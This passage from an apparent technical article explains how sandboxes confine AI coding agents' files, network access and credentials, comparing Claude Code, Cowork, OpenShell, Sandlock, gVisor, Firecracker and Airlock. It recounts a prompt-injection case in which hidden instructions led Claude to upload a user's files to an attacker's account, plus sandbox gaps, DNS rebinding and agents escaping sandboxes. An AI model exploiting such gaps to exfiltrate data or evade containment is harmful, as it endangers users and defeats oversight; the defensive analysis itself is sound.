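On macOS, Claude Code uses the built-in sandboxing framework, Seatbelt. Child processes inherit its limits, as they do with Landlock. Seatbelt also works on Alice's real file tree, so the isolation depends on the rules selecting the right paths. One of Anthropic's example settings blocks the home directory except for the project, which it writes as `.`. In a project's own settings file, the dot means the project folder. If Alice copies the rule to her personal settings, the dot means Claude Code's configuration folder, and the agent can no longer read the project.

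OpenBSD's `unveil` combines features of both approaches. It works on the shared file tree, but the first call hides everything except a chosen path, and later calls can add paths to the visible list until the program locks it. According to OpenBSD's *unveil*, a request for a path that is not on the list fails as if the file did not exist. An agent therefore can't tell a hidden file from a missing one. If it asks for the wrong kind of access to a listed path, it gets a permission error instead.

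A companion call, `pledge`, restricts a program by type of operation rather than by location. OpenBSD's *pledge(2)* divides the system's operations into about three dozen groups, such as reading files, using the internet and starting programs. The program lists the groups it will need, and the system usually kills it if it tries to use any other. The program can be set to receive an error instead, which would suit a coding agent better because the agent could read the error and try something else.

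A newly started program has none of the `unveil` restrictions of the program that started it, so Alice's agent would lose its private view of files as soon as it ran a compiler. `pledge` can set limits for the next program in advance, for example by denying it network access, but these limits can't be set for individual files. Forbidding the agent to start programs would preserve the restrictions but make the agent nearly useless for fixing bugs. OpenBSD intends `unveil` for developers who know which files their own program needs, and calls hiding files from arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept" because programs behave badly when their files unexpectedly disappear.

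| Mechanism | Result if the agent asks for the hidden or blocked SSH key | Programs the agent starts |
|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | No such file | Same view |
| Landlock | Permission denied | Same restrictions |
| Seatbelt | Refused | Same restrictions |
| `unveil` | No such file | No `unveil` restrictions |

### Letting the agent change files

Hiding Alice's other files doesn't protect the project itself, which her agent has to change. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, can be given read-only access to a folder, read-write access, or read-write access without deletion. The last kind protects against a careless cleanup, but if the agent can still overwrite files, their contents may be just as hard to recover as if it had deleted them. A launcher can do something similar with Landlock by letting the agent write files but not remove them. The agent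 then can't rename files either, because Landlock treats renaming a file as removing it from its old location.

Write access can also have effects outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns against letting an agent write to directories that contain programs or to the file that configures Alice's command line. The agent could leave code there that runs with all her rights the next time she opens a terminal. The project folder carries some of the same risk, because Alice will eventually run what is in it. Since `bwrap` applies its options in order, she can bind the whole project as writable and then rebind a subfolder as read-only, such as the one holding the scripts that git runs automatically.

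A copy-on-write workspace lets the agent change any file without altering the original. Linux provides this through OverlayFS, which stacks a writable layer on top of one or more lower layers and shows the agent the combined files. When the agent edits a file from a lower layer, OverlayFS puts the edited version in the writable layer and leaves the original unchanged. A union directory on Plan 9 does not protect the originals in this way.

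Arch Linux describes two ways to use such a workspace with `bwrap`. The `--tmp-overlay` option keeps changes in memory and discards them when the run ends, which suits an experiment. The `--overlay` option writes them to a directory Alice chooses. After the run, she can inspect the directory, then delete it to discard the changes or copy them into the project to commit them.

`bwrap` has no command for committing changes, so Alice or another program has to do it. Copying files back is not enough, because OverlayFS records a deletion by putting a marker called a whiteout in the writable layer, and a commit has to turn each marker into a real deletion. Also, a Landlock rule for one of the layers does not apply to the combined directory. A copy-on-write workspace lets Alice postpone deciding whether to trust the agent's work, but if she commits the changes without reading them, she is no safer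 than if the agent had edited the project directly.

### A private view for every task

Training a coding agent can require over a hundred sandboxes at once. Developers usually give each task a container, which combines several namespaces with an image, a stored set of the files that the task's programs need. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the containers with a mount namespace, `chroot` and a private directory for each task. It copies the project and its Python libraries into that directory and uses bind mounts for what tasks can share, including the Python installations. The libraries for a typical task take up about 100 MB.

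They compared this with containers on two collections of programming tasks, SWE-smith and SWE-bench Verified:

| Measurement | Containers | SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for SWE-smith | 295 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Storage for SWE-bench Verified | 605 GB | 89 GB |
| Time to prepare one environment | 89–91 seconds | 23–24 seconds |

Yuan and colleagues put the storage at about 5% of what containers need. That is right for SWE-smith, but the figure for SWE-bench Verified is about 15%. The SWE-smith comparison may also overstate the savings. It lists 50,000 tasks for both methods, but only about 20,000 worked with the standard installation commands, and the researchers dropped the rest from training.

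The training results were similar. Three models solved 8.6%, 12.4% and 16.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified after training with containers, and 9.2%, 11.8% and 16.8% after training with SWE-MiniSandbox. So a separate file view for each task can use few resources, at least for Python projects that need little from the rest of the system. Most of the storage saving comes from sharing system files instead of storing them in images, so a container system that shared more would also need less space.

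These numbers don't measure how well the sandboxes would contain a hostile agent. Yuan and colleagues bind system directories such as `/root`, `/mnt` and `/dev` into each sandbox. That may be acceptable on a machine used only for training, but on Alice's computer it could expose other disks and devices.

### Links and project settings

The program that builds a private view usually runs outside it with all of Alice's rights, so the view does not prevent that program's mistakes. Anthropic gives the example of a symbolic link inside a permitted folder that points outside the folder. If the program checks the link's path before following the link, it will approve the path and then open a file outside the folder. The program should instead find out where the link leads and check that location.

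Even then, somebody may change the link after the check but before the use. Bubblewrap always accesses files as the user who started it instead of relying on such checks, so changing a link can't make it open a file that Alice couldn't open herself. This protects other users and the system, but it doesn't protect Alice's own files from her agent. A launcher that accepts folder names from an untrusted source therefore still needs to resolve them first.

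Another mistake is to act on a folder's settings before the user has decided to trust it. A project can contain a Claude Code settings file that defines hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points. Claude Code used to read this file at startup, before asking whether Alice trusted the folder. If she downloaded a stranger's project to review it, the stranger's command could run before she had answered. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the folder before reading or running anything from its settings.

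The question about trust covers more than hooks, because project settings can also change the sandbox. Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges the lists of writable paths from all its settings files, so a project can add paths to those that Alice has allowed. If she trusts the folder, she also accepts its changes to the agent's view. An agent that could edit those settings might widen its own view for a later run. musemamba reports that Claude Code always prevents sandboxed commands from writing to its settings files, but the same post is mistaken about credentials, so Alice would do well to test this herself.

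## Private views of the network and of credentials

The `bwrap` command above hides most of Alice's files from her agent, but the agent can still send whatever it reads to any server. The option `--unshare-net` gives the agent its own network namespace, which contains only a loopback device and not Alice's network card. Programs in the same sandbox can connect to one another through the loopback device, but they can't connect to other machines.

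The bug fix needs a package from the registry, so the sandbox must have one controlled connection to the outside. A Unix (local) socket can provide it. According to the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*, a network namespace isolates abstract Unix sockets, which have no path in the file tree. It does not block Unix sockets that have a path, so a sandboxed program can use one if the path is in its view of the files.

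### How a download leaves the sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code uses a Unix socket to connect its sandbox to a proxy, a program that makes network connections for other programs. This one is an egress proxy, because it handles egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox. It runs outside the sandbox with Alice's normal network access. Suppose the agent runs npm, a tool that downloads JavaScript packages:

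1. Claude Code has set environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which direct network tools to a proxy. npm reads the variable and connects to the address in it, which is inside the sandbox.
2. A small relay program passes the data through the Unix socket to the proxy.
3. npm requests a connection to `registry.npmjs.org` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
4. The proxy compares the host name with Alice's lists of allowed and denied domains.
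5. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its numeric address. It refuses the connection if it finds only local addresses, such as those of Alice's own machine.
6. The proxy opens the connection and copies data in both directions. npm and the registry encrypt their exchange, so the proxy has the destination but can't read the request.

The list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code normally asks Alice, who can allow it for the session or permanently. She can also have Claude Code refuse every unlisted domain without asking. That setting matters most for unattended work. According to Anthropic, in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, Claude Code lets commands connect to unlisted domains unless the setting is on.

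A program that ignores the environment variables has no other route to the network, so its connection fails even if the destination is on the list. Most database drivers and the plain `ssh` command ignore them.

macOS has no network namespaces, so there Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. The difference matters when the agent tests a web server. On Linux, the sandbox has a private `localhost`, the name a machine uses for itself, so the agent can start a server and connect to it without reaching Alice's other services. On macOS, the agent needs a setting that opens every port on the real `localhost`, including those of any database or debugger Alice is running.

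On Plan 9, Alice could get much the same result from a substitute `/net`. Both designs rely on the program that checks the destinations, and such programs have faults. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one in the software behind Claude Code's sandbox. An empty list of allowed domains should have blocked all network access, but the software did not properly enforce this. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 0.0.16.

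### Why file and network limits need each other

An agent that can read Alice's SSH key and connect anywhere can send the key to a stranger. If the agent has no network access but can write to all her files, it can plant code that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access. Claude Code has a setting that turns off only the file limits, and Anthropic warns that commands could then gain more access in this way.

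Each limit also protects against gaps in the other. In the exercise where Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials, either hiding the credentials file or blocking the connection would have stopped the theft. If Alice forgets to hide a file, a short list of allowed destinations leaves the agent few places to send it.

This works only if both limits apply to everything the agent can use. Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox, like its file tools, so the domain list for shell commands doesn't restrict it. Alice can also exempt a command that fails in the sandbox, such as `docker`, and neither limit then applies to it. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a single boundary to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox software.

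### Rules for ports, hosts and requests

The simplest network rules specify only a port. Landlock can restrict a process to port 443, and the kernel enforces this without a proxy. But the rule in Salaün's example contains only a port number and the permitted action, with no host. The package registry and a stranger's server both accept connections on port 443, so a rule like this for that port allows connections to both.

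A host rule separates them, but it relies on names, while computers connect to numeric addresses. The owner of a domain decides which address its name leads to. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner changes the address after the name has passed a check, so that the approved name leads somewhere else, perhaps to a machine on Alice's private network. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the result for the whole run, so later changes to the address have no effect.

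Sandlock fixes the address of every permitted name, so it does not accept wildcards such as `*.example.com`. A service that changes its address during a long run would presumably become unreachable. Claude Code accepts wildcards because it looks names up as commands connect. Instead of fixing addresses, it relies on the check for local addresses, which was added in version 2.1.284. Before then, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name led to. It still permits names that lead to a company's private network, since many companies run legitimate services there.

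Even a correct address may not identify one service, because large hosting companies serve many sites from the same address. Wang and Zheng point out that a program with access to a model service's address may also be able to reach an attacker's service there. Checking host names has a related weakness, because the proxy has to accept the name the program supplies if it can't read the encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use an approved name to reach a different host.

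More detailed rules apply to individual requests. A web request has a method, such as GET to retrieve something or POST to submit something, and a path that identifies the item or operation. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, can check both. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* gives the example of a policy that lets git download code from GitHub but not upload it. Git uses POST for both, so a rule about methods alone couldn't distinguish them. The path for downloading ends in `git-upload-pack` and the path for uploading ends in `git-receive-pack` (the names describe what the server does), and the policy allows only the first.

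| Rule specifies | Example | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 443 | Web traffic from services on other ports | The registry from a stranger's web server |
| Host | `registry.npmjs.org` | The registry from a stranger's server | Downloading a package from publishing one |
| Method and path | GET, any path | Downloading from publishing | A normal request from one with stolen data in its address |

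Path rules are easy to get wrong. In OpenShell, `*` stands for exactly one part of a path. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* uses `/repos/*/issues` as an example of a rule for GitHub, but GitHub's path for creating an issue contains both an owner and a project name, so the rule would not match it. This mistake only blocks legitimate work. A pattern that is too broad would do more harm and be harder to notice, because it would not make legitimate requests fail. NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting in a mode that records violations without blocking them, which gives no protection, and switching to enforcement once the rules match what the agent needs.

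OpenShell's rules also list the programs that may connect to each destination. For example, Alice can let Python's package installer connect to the Python registry without giving every program in the sandbox access. The restriction is weaker when a listed program can run other code. The default policy lets `node`, which runs JavaScript, connect to Anthropic's service, so any script the agent writes for `node` can probably connect too.

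### Why inspection needs an extra certificate

To check methods and paths, a proxy has to read requests that TLS, the web's usual encryption protocol, is meant to hide from anyone between the two ends. When npm connects to the registry, the registry presents a certificate that links its name to a cryptographic key. npm accepts the certificate only if a certificate authority that npm trusts has signed it. The proxy's operator can't get such a certificate for a name they don't own.

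The person who sets up the sandbox can solve this by creating a new certificate authority and adding it to the authorities that programs in the sandbox trust. The proxy then presents its own certificate for `registry.npmjs.org`, decrypts the request and checks it. If the rules allow the request, the proxy sends it to the real registry over a second encrypted connection.

OpenShell sensibly creates a temporary certificate authority for each sandbox. Anyone who has an authority's private key can impersonate any website to the programs that trust it, so Alice would not want her own browser to trust the sandbox's authority. The proxy can also read everything the agent sends, including passwords, which makes it a more valuable target. Sandlock makes inspection optional. Claude Code does not decrypt traffic by default, and its experimental setting for doing so supports credential handling but doesn't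 add content filtering.

### Files that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork showed how much a host rule can still allow. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, where the only folders available from the user's computer are the chosen folder and Claude's settings folder. Its list of allowed hosts included `api.anthropic.com`, the address of Anthropic's service, because the product can't work without it.

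An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could get files out through a destination the proxy allowed. The attack began with a malicious file in the user's folder, which contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file service. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on its list.

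Anthropic now describes the allowlist as "a capability grant" rather than a filter on destinations, because approving a domain makes every function behind it available to the agent. In this case, approving Anthropic's service also approved uploads to any Anthropic account. Alice's agent has the same problem with npm, because the registry accepts new packages at the same host that supplies existing ones. A rule that allows the host for downloads therefore also lets the agent publish her files under someone else's account. Allowing only GET requests would prevent that. Docker gives a similar warning about `github.com`, where anybody can post content.

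A rule restricting methods and paths might not have been enough to protect Cowork. It could have blocked the file service entirely, but if Cowork needed that service, the rule could not have distinguished the attacker's upload from a legitimate one, because both would have used the same host, method and path. The uploads differed in the key, which determined whose account received the files.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a new proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and passes on only those that carry the session token issued to that machine. The proxy also rejects request headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. The check takes place inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's, so they would accept a valid token from another account.

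The case only partly supports Anthropic's conclusion that custom components are weaker than established ones. Anthropic's own proxy failed while the virtual machine held, but the old proxy applied its list correctly, and a well-tested proxy with the same list would also have let the files through. The designers had misunderstood what the list meant.

### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

Some of the agent's work requires credentials. If Alice wants it to open a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the project, GitHub has to verify that the request comes from her. She could put her GitHub token in the sandbox, but an injected instruction might then make the agent send the token elsewhere. Alternatively, she can leave the token outside the sandbox and have a trusted program use it for the agent.

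Plan 9 has had such a program, called factotum, since the early 2000s. Cox, Grosse and colleagues (2002) describe it in *Security in Plan 9* as a process that holds a user's keys and proves the user's identity to other services. They followed the example of the SSH agent, which does this for SSH keys. Their main aim was to move the complicated login code out of individual programs so that they could repair it in one place.

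Factotum is a file server, like most Plan 9 services. A mail program that needs to log in opens the file `/mnt/factotum/rpc` and describes the key it needs, for example by protocol and server. It then relays messages between factotum and the mail server until the login succeeds. The mail program doesn't need to understand the messages and can't extract the secret from them. Listing the keys shows their descriptions but not their secret parts.

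Factotum also protects the keys from Alice's other programs. These programs could normally read factotum's memory through `/proc`, because they run as the same user. Cox and colleagues therefore added a command that makes a process's memory private, and another that stops the kernel from copying that memory to disk. Since factotum appears as files, a private namespace controls access to it. Alice can leave `/mnt/factotum` out of her agent's view. When she works on a remote machine, she can attach her own terminal's factotum there, so the keys never leave the terminal.

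Factotum hands over the secret itself for one kind of login, in which the program has to send a plain password. Many web services now work similarly and require a key or token in every request. A program that only relays login messages is not enough for these services, so something outside the sandbox has to add the secret to each request after it leaves the agent.

OpenShell does this, and *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) outlines its parts. Alice gives her policies and credentials to a gateway, which starts a supervisor for each agent. The supervisor is a trusted program outside the sandbox that decides on requests the kernel's fixed rules cannot settle. Inside the sandbox, a small program called the broker starts the agent, intercepts its network calls and forwards them to the supervisor. An outer barrier blocks every other network path. The broker has no special rights,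 so an agent that took control of it would still have to go through the supervisor.

NVIDIA's *Providers* explains what happens to a credential:

1. OpenShell sets an environment variable such as `GITHUB_TOKEN` to a meaningless placeholder instead of the real token.
2. A program in the sandbox reads the placeholder and puts it in a request to GitHub, as it would with a real token.
3. OpenShell checks that the network policy allows this program to make this request.
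4. It checks separately that the credential is valid for the request's host, port and path.
5. If both checks succeed, it replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

The separate check on the credential matters when the allowlist is long. Suppose Alice has also allowed `uploads.example.com`. The agent can connect to it, but if a request contains the GitHub placeholder, OpenShell refuses the request and records a security finding. It also refuses unrecognized or expired placeholders. An attacker who steals a placeholder can't use it outside the sandbox.

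Claude Code can mask credentials in a similar way, but its defaults are looser. If Alice doesn't list the hosts that may receive a credential, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to any allowed host. She can also mask just the secret in a file by giving a pattern that matches it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default warns her and leaves the real file readable, at least on Linux. Anthropic recommends blocking the whole file if the pattern might miss a secret. A project's own settings can't turn masking on, because masking authorizes the proxy to send a real credential to a host.

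Replacing a placeholder with the real key doesn't work for every service. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature that the program computes from the contents with a secret key. A program that has only a placeholder computes the wrong signature, so the proxy has to sign the request again with the real key. OpenShell and Claude Code can both do this, but Claude Code can't for some requests, including streaming uploads.

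### Using a key without reading it

Cox and colleagues recognized in 2002 that hiding a key does not prevent its misuse. An intruder who took over one of the user's processes could not read the keys in factotum, but could use factotum to log in with them. OpenShell has the same weakness. If an injected instruction makes Alice's agent try to delete a project on GitHub, and her policy allows that request, the supervisor will add her real token and forward the request. The supervisor is then a confused deputy, like the Fortran compiler. Abdollahi and colleagues cite incidents at OpenAI in which agents escaped their sandboxes. They move the supervisor to a separate virtual machine for better protection, but their design's guarantees exclude the misuse of authorized services.

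Keeping Alice's token outside the sandbox is still a large improvement. A thief with a copy of the token could use it from anywhere until she cancelled it. An attacker who controls only the agent can use it only while the sandbox has access, at the permitted destinations, and through a program that can check and record each request.

A user can give the most sensitive keys, such as those for bank accounts, the attribute `confirm`. Factotum then waits for approval in a window on the user's screen each time a program tries to use one. This may work for keys that programs seldom need, but it would work badly for a GitHub token that an agent uses all day. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

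A credential with fewer rights limits the harm without relying on anybody's attention. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced rights for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own. (A token can also name the person who delegated the work.)

Abdollahi and colleagues note that a server can also reveal a credential by accident, for example by sending back the headers it received. OpenShell does not alter the content of responses, so the agent would then receive the real token. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest credentials based on public-key cryptography, where the client proves it has a secret without sending it, as in many of the logins that factotum handles.

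For git, Anthropic checks more than hosts and paths. In the cloud version of Claude Code, git has only a limited credential, which it presents to a special proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the operation, including whether git is pushing to the branch (a separate line of changes) set for the session. It attaches the real GitHub token only after these checks pass. An injected instruction therefore can't make the agent overwrite the main branch through the proxy, but it can still make the agent push harmful code to the permitted branch, where Alice has to find it before she merges.

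## What enforces the boundary and what it costs

Every private view depends on code that the agent must not be able to subvert. The Linux kernel maintains the view that bubblewrap sets up, and OpenShell's supervisor controls where Alice's real GitHub token goes. If her agent can exploit a fault in that code, her lists of files and hosts may no longer limit it. Sandbox designs differ in how much code must be free of such faults and how much of that code the agent can reach.

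### Rules in a shared kernel

With bubblewrap, Landlock or an ordinary container, the agent makes its system calls to the host kernel, which runs the rest of Alice's computer and also enforces the agent's limits. A flaw in any part of the kernel that the agent can call might therefore give the agent access to the whole machine, including the SSH key, even if the rules forbid it. gVisor, a sandbox project that avoids this arrangement, describes a program running this way as "one system call away from host compromise". gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw that let an ordinary program take control of system memory. Developers can readily fix such flaws, but attackers exploit them more often than any other kind.

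A launcher can expose less kernel code by using seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a process's system calls, but it is hard to choose which calls to block. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, and cites a count of 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation. A coding agent has to build and test whatever project it gets, so the number it needs is closer to 224.

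Filtering system calls can still help. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, so blocking rarely used calls may put a disproportionate share of bugs out of reach. But common calls can also lead into rarely used code. The boundary holds only if the filter's rules and all the kernel code behind the remaining calls are free of exploitable faults.

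### Sandlock's fixed rules and supervisor

Sandlock accepts the risk of a shared kernel and tries to get as much control as possible without administrator rights. Wang and Zheng divide its decisions according to when the answer is known. Alice knows before the agent starts that it may write to the project folder, so Sandlock turns that permission into a Landlock rule, which the kernel enforces by itself. A seccomp filter refuses some system calls outright. Other decisions depend on what the agent asks for while it runs, such as a connection to a particular host, and these go to a supervisor:

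1. The agent's process makes the "connect" system call, which refers to an address stored in the process's memory.
2. The kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the address and checks the copy against the allowlist.
4. If the address passes, the supervisor obtains a duplicate of the process's socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address.
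5. The process receives the result as if the kernel had handled the call normally.

The kernel would read the address from the process's memory again if the supervisor simply approved the call and let the kernel continue. That would be simpler, but another thread of the same program might have changed the address since the check. Symbolic links are troublesome because of the same gap between check and use.

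The supervisor can't start a program on the agent's behalf in this way, because the new program has to replace the process that made the call. If Alice wants to inspect a command's arguments before it starts, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could change them, and refuses to start the command if it can't.

This inspection lets Alice change the rules during a task. For example, the agent needs the network to install packages but may not need it to run the tests, so she can have Sandlock withdraw network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against treating a command's name as a barrier, since hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version. The name is only a signal to tighten the rules that the kernel and the supervisor enforce.

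Sandlock is also designed not to run if the kernel's version of Landlock is older than version 6. For software meant only for confinement, that seems better than running with weaker restrictions.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allows and denies what its policy specifies:

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Read a file outside the permitted paths | Denied |
| Read a file inside them | Allowed |
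| Write outside the permitted paths | Denied |
| Write inside them | Allowed |
| Connect to a host not on the allowlist | Refused |
| Connect to a host on the allowlist | Allowed |
| Read a private directory without permission | Denied |
| Read the same directory from a sandbox with permission | Allowed |
| Create more processes than a limit of 4 | Error |
| Use more memory than a limit of 64 MB | Process ended |

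All ten outcomes were correct. But these were ordinary requests, with no attempts to break out, so the checks provide little evidence of how Sandlock would fare against an attacker.

On a six-core workstation, Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds to run a trivial command, of which about 5 were overhead. Docker took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. An agent that runs thirty commands a minute, each in a new container, would lose about eight seconds of every minute to Docker's overhead. It could avoid most of that loss by keeping one container running for the whole session, so Sandlock's advantage is greatest when every command gets a fresh sandbox.

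Wang and Zheng also measured Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory and handles many small requests:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of no sandbox |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of no sandbox |
| 99th-percentile response time | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long |

The differences between Sandlock and no sandbox are within the variation between runs. However, this test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so the supervisor did not have to handle each message. When it did, a 256-byte message and its reply took 55 microseconds, compared with 20 without a sandbox and 19 in Docker. The extra 35 microseconds would matter to a busy database but hardly matter to a coding agent, whose calls to a language model each take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds.

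Some of Sandlock's limits are weaker than the kernel's own. Its memory limit, for example, counts only the address space that a program requests through certain system calls, so it misses some kinds of growth that bypass those calls. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for buggy programs, but they recommend cgroups, the kernel's mechanism for limiting resource use, against programs that deliberately try to exhaust memory.

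Wang and Zheng assume that the host kernel, the supervisor and the program that runs the agent are trustworthy. Their threat model excludes kernel flaws, attackers who already have special privileges on the machine, deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources, and side channels, which reveal information through effects such as timing. Sandlock is therefore a sensible way for Alice to confine her own agent's commands. For hostile programs from many customers on one machine, Wang and Zheng say "a microVM [a small virtual machine] remains the right answer".

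### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor puts another kernel between the agent and the host kernel. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. If a process in the sandbox asks for its own process number, the Sentry finds the number in its own table and replies without calling the host. Other requests need the host's help, but the Sentry then makes a call of its own and never passes on the agent's.

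The Sentry has few rights. It runs in an empty mount namespace, and in the strictest configurations it can't open files or create network sockets on the host. A separate process, the Gofer, opens the permitted files and passes them to the Sentry. An attacker who took control of the Sentry would still be confined to a narrow sandbox.

According to gVisor, an escape requires faults in both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. This is an improvement on a shared kernel, where one fault can be enough. The claim leaves out the Gofer, though. If the Gofer handed over the wrong file, the agent could presumably read it without attacking either kernel. An error in the software that starts the sandbox could also start a container without gVisor. gVisor does not stop side-channel attacks on the processor and relies on the host's protections against them.

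Anthropic uses gVisor to run the code that Claude writes in claude.ai, its chat service. This code runs on Anthropic's servers and never on the user's computer, so the sandbox is mainly meant to protect the servers and isolate customers from each other.

gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for computation or memory access, because the agent's instructions run directly on the processor. System calls are slower because each one passes through the Sentry. Redis slows down a lot because it does little work between calls, and a web server that repeatedly delivered one small file also performed poorly. The published measurements mostly use an older way of intercepting system calls, the slowest that gVisor offered, so they are a better guide to which programs slow down than to how much. The slowdown would probably be noticeable when Alice's agent compiles a project with thousands of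 small files, and much less so during a long calculation.

Some software may not work under gVisor. The sandbox lacks any Linux feature that gVisor has not reimplemented, and some build tools depend on unusual details of system calls. Setting up a sandbox with gVisor's own network software requires administrator rights, although gVisor drops them before any untrusted code runs.

### Virtual machines

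A virtual machine contains a complete guest kernel, and a cautious designer assumes the agent may take it over. Guest code runs directly on the processor until it needs something from outside, such as data from its virtual disk. The processor then stops the guest and gives control to the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. On Linux, the hypervisor usually consists of KVM, which is part of the host kernel, and a virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program that imitates disks, network cards and other devices.

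This boundary holds only if the processor's virtualization features, KVM, the monitor and the parts of the host kernel that they use have no exploitable faults. The guest kernel can have such faults without breaking the boundary, so Alice's agent can use all of the guest kernel's system calls, and nobody has to decide which of the 224 to block.

The code on the host side can still be large. QEMU, a widely used monitor, has over 1.4 million lines of code, and KVM adds another 120,000. Amazon developed Firecracker for its cloud services as a replacement for QEMU. It has about 50,000 lines of code, written in Rust, another language that prevents many memory errors. Firecracker is smaller mostly because it leaves out features. It imitates network cards, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller, while QEMU supports more than 40 devices.

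Agache and colleagues also gave the guest a plain virtual disk instead of sharing folders from the host. File systems are large and complicated, and sharing one would expose more host code to the guest. A virtual disk suits Amazon's customers but is awkward for Alice, who wants the agent to edit an existing folder. She would have to copy the project into the virtual machine and back out, or use a product that shares folders and accept that more host code is exposed.

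Firecracker itself runs inside a sandbox called the jailer, which gives it a `chroot` with a handful of files, private views of processes and the network, and a filter that permits 24 system calls. A guest that took control of Firecracker would still have to escape this sandbox. Each virtual machine starts running the customer's program in less than 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 MB of extra memory, so a server can hold thousands of them.

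gVisor's documentation calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", but its security model argues that virtualization hardware alone doesn't make a system safer. The code that imitates a device can be more complicated than a system call, and monitors often run without a sandbox of their own. gVisor has an interest in this comparison, but the argument is sound, and Firecracker's short device list and jailer address both points. Sharing a processor remains a risk in either design. Amazon turns off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share one processor core, to make side-channel attacks harder.

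Claude Cowork uses the virtualization software that Apple and Microsoft provide with their operating systems. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms. Two operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine, while the other four depend on the guest. The proxy that Anthropic added after the file uploads also runs inside the virtual machine, so an agent that took over the guest kernel could presumably bypass it.

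This kind of isolation also hides an agent's activity from a company's own security software. Companies often run software that monitors every process on an employee's computer, but Cowork's virtual machine appears as a single process whose contents the software can't inspect. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

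### Airlock's two protected machines

In the designs above, the host kernel or the hypervisor separates the agent from the code that supervises it. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock for cases where the agent has taken over its own virtual machine and the host may be working with it. They run the agent and OpenShell's supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor and its firmware protect even from the host's kernel and hypervisor.

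Airlock uses Arm's version of this technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The agent's machine has two devices for contact with the outside, one for sockets and one for files, and the supervisor's machine serves both. To read a file:

1. The agent's kernel places the request in memory that only the two machines share.
2. The firmware notifies the supervisor's machine without involving the host.
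3. A file service there finds the path, without following links out of the exported folder, and asks a policy engine whether to allow the request.
4. The file service places the data or an error in the shared memory, and the firmware notifies the agent's machine.

Landlock can still apply its own rules inside the agent's machine, but the outer check also covers the agent's kernel, which Landlock can't restrict. Network requests go to the supervisor, as they do in OpenShell without Airlock. (The supervisor's machine also keeps an audit log.)

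The boundary holds only if the processor, the firmware and the supervisor's entire machine have no exploitable faults. That machine runs its own Linux kernel, so the amount of trusted code isn't small, but the agent can reach it only through two devices and the firmware's small interface, instead of through hundreds of system calls. The host can still stop or delay both machines, and an agent that colludes with the host may be able to signal through timing. The design makes no guarantees against physical attacks or hardware faults.

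No commercial processor with CCA was available for the tests. Abdollahi and colleagues checked Airlock's functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a development board that imitates CCA in software. The board lacks the hardware checks that would protect the machines' memory, so the measurements estimate what Airlock would cost and do not test how well the hardware would isolate the agent. The comparison is with a single confidential machine:

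| Measurement | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 118% slower |
| Network throughput between agent and supervisor | 51–70% lower |
| Reading files already in the agent's memory | Within 1% |
| Writing 4 KB blocks directly to disk | 13% lower throughput |
| Writing 4 KB blocks and waiting until each is safely stored | 35% lower throughput |
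| Whole agent task | 7% slower |

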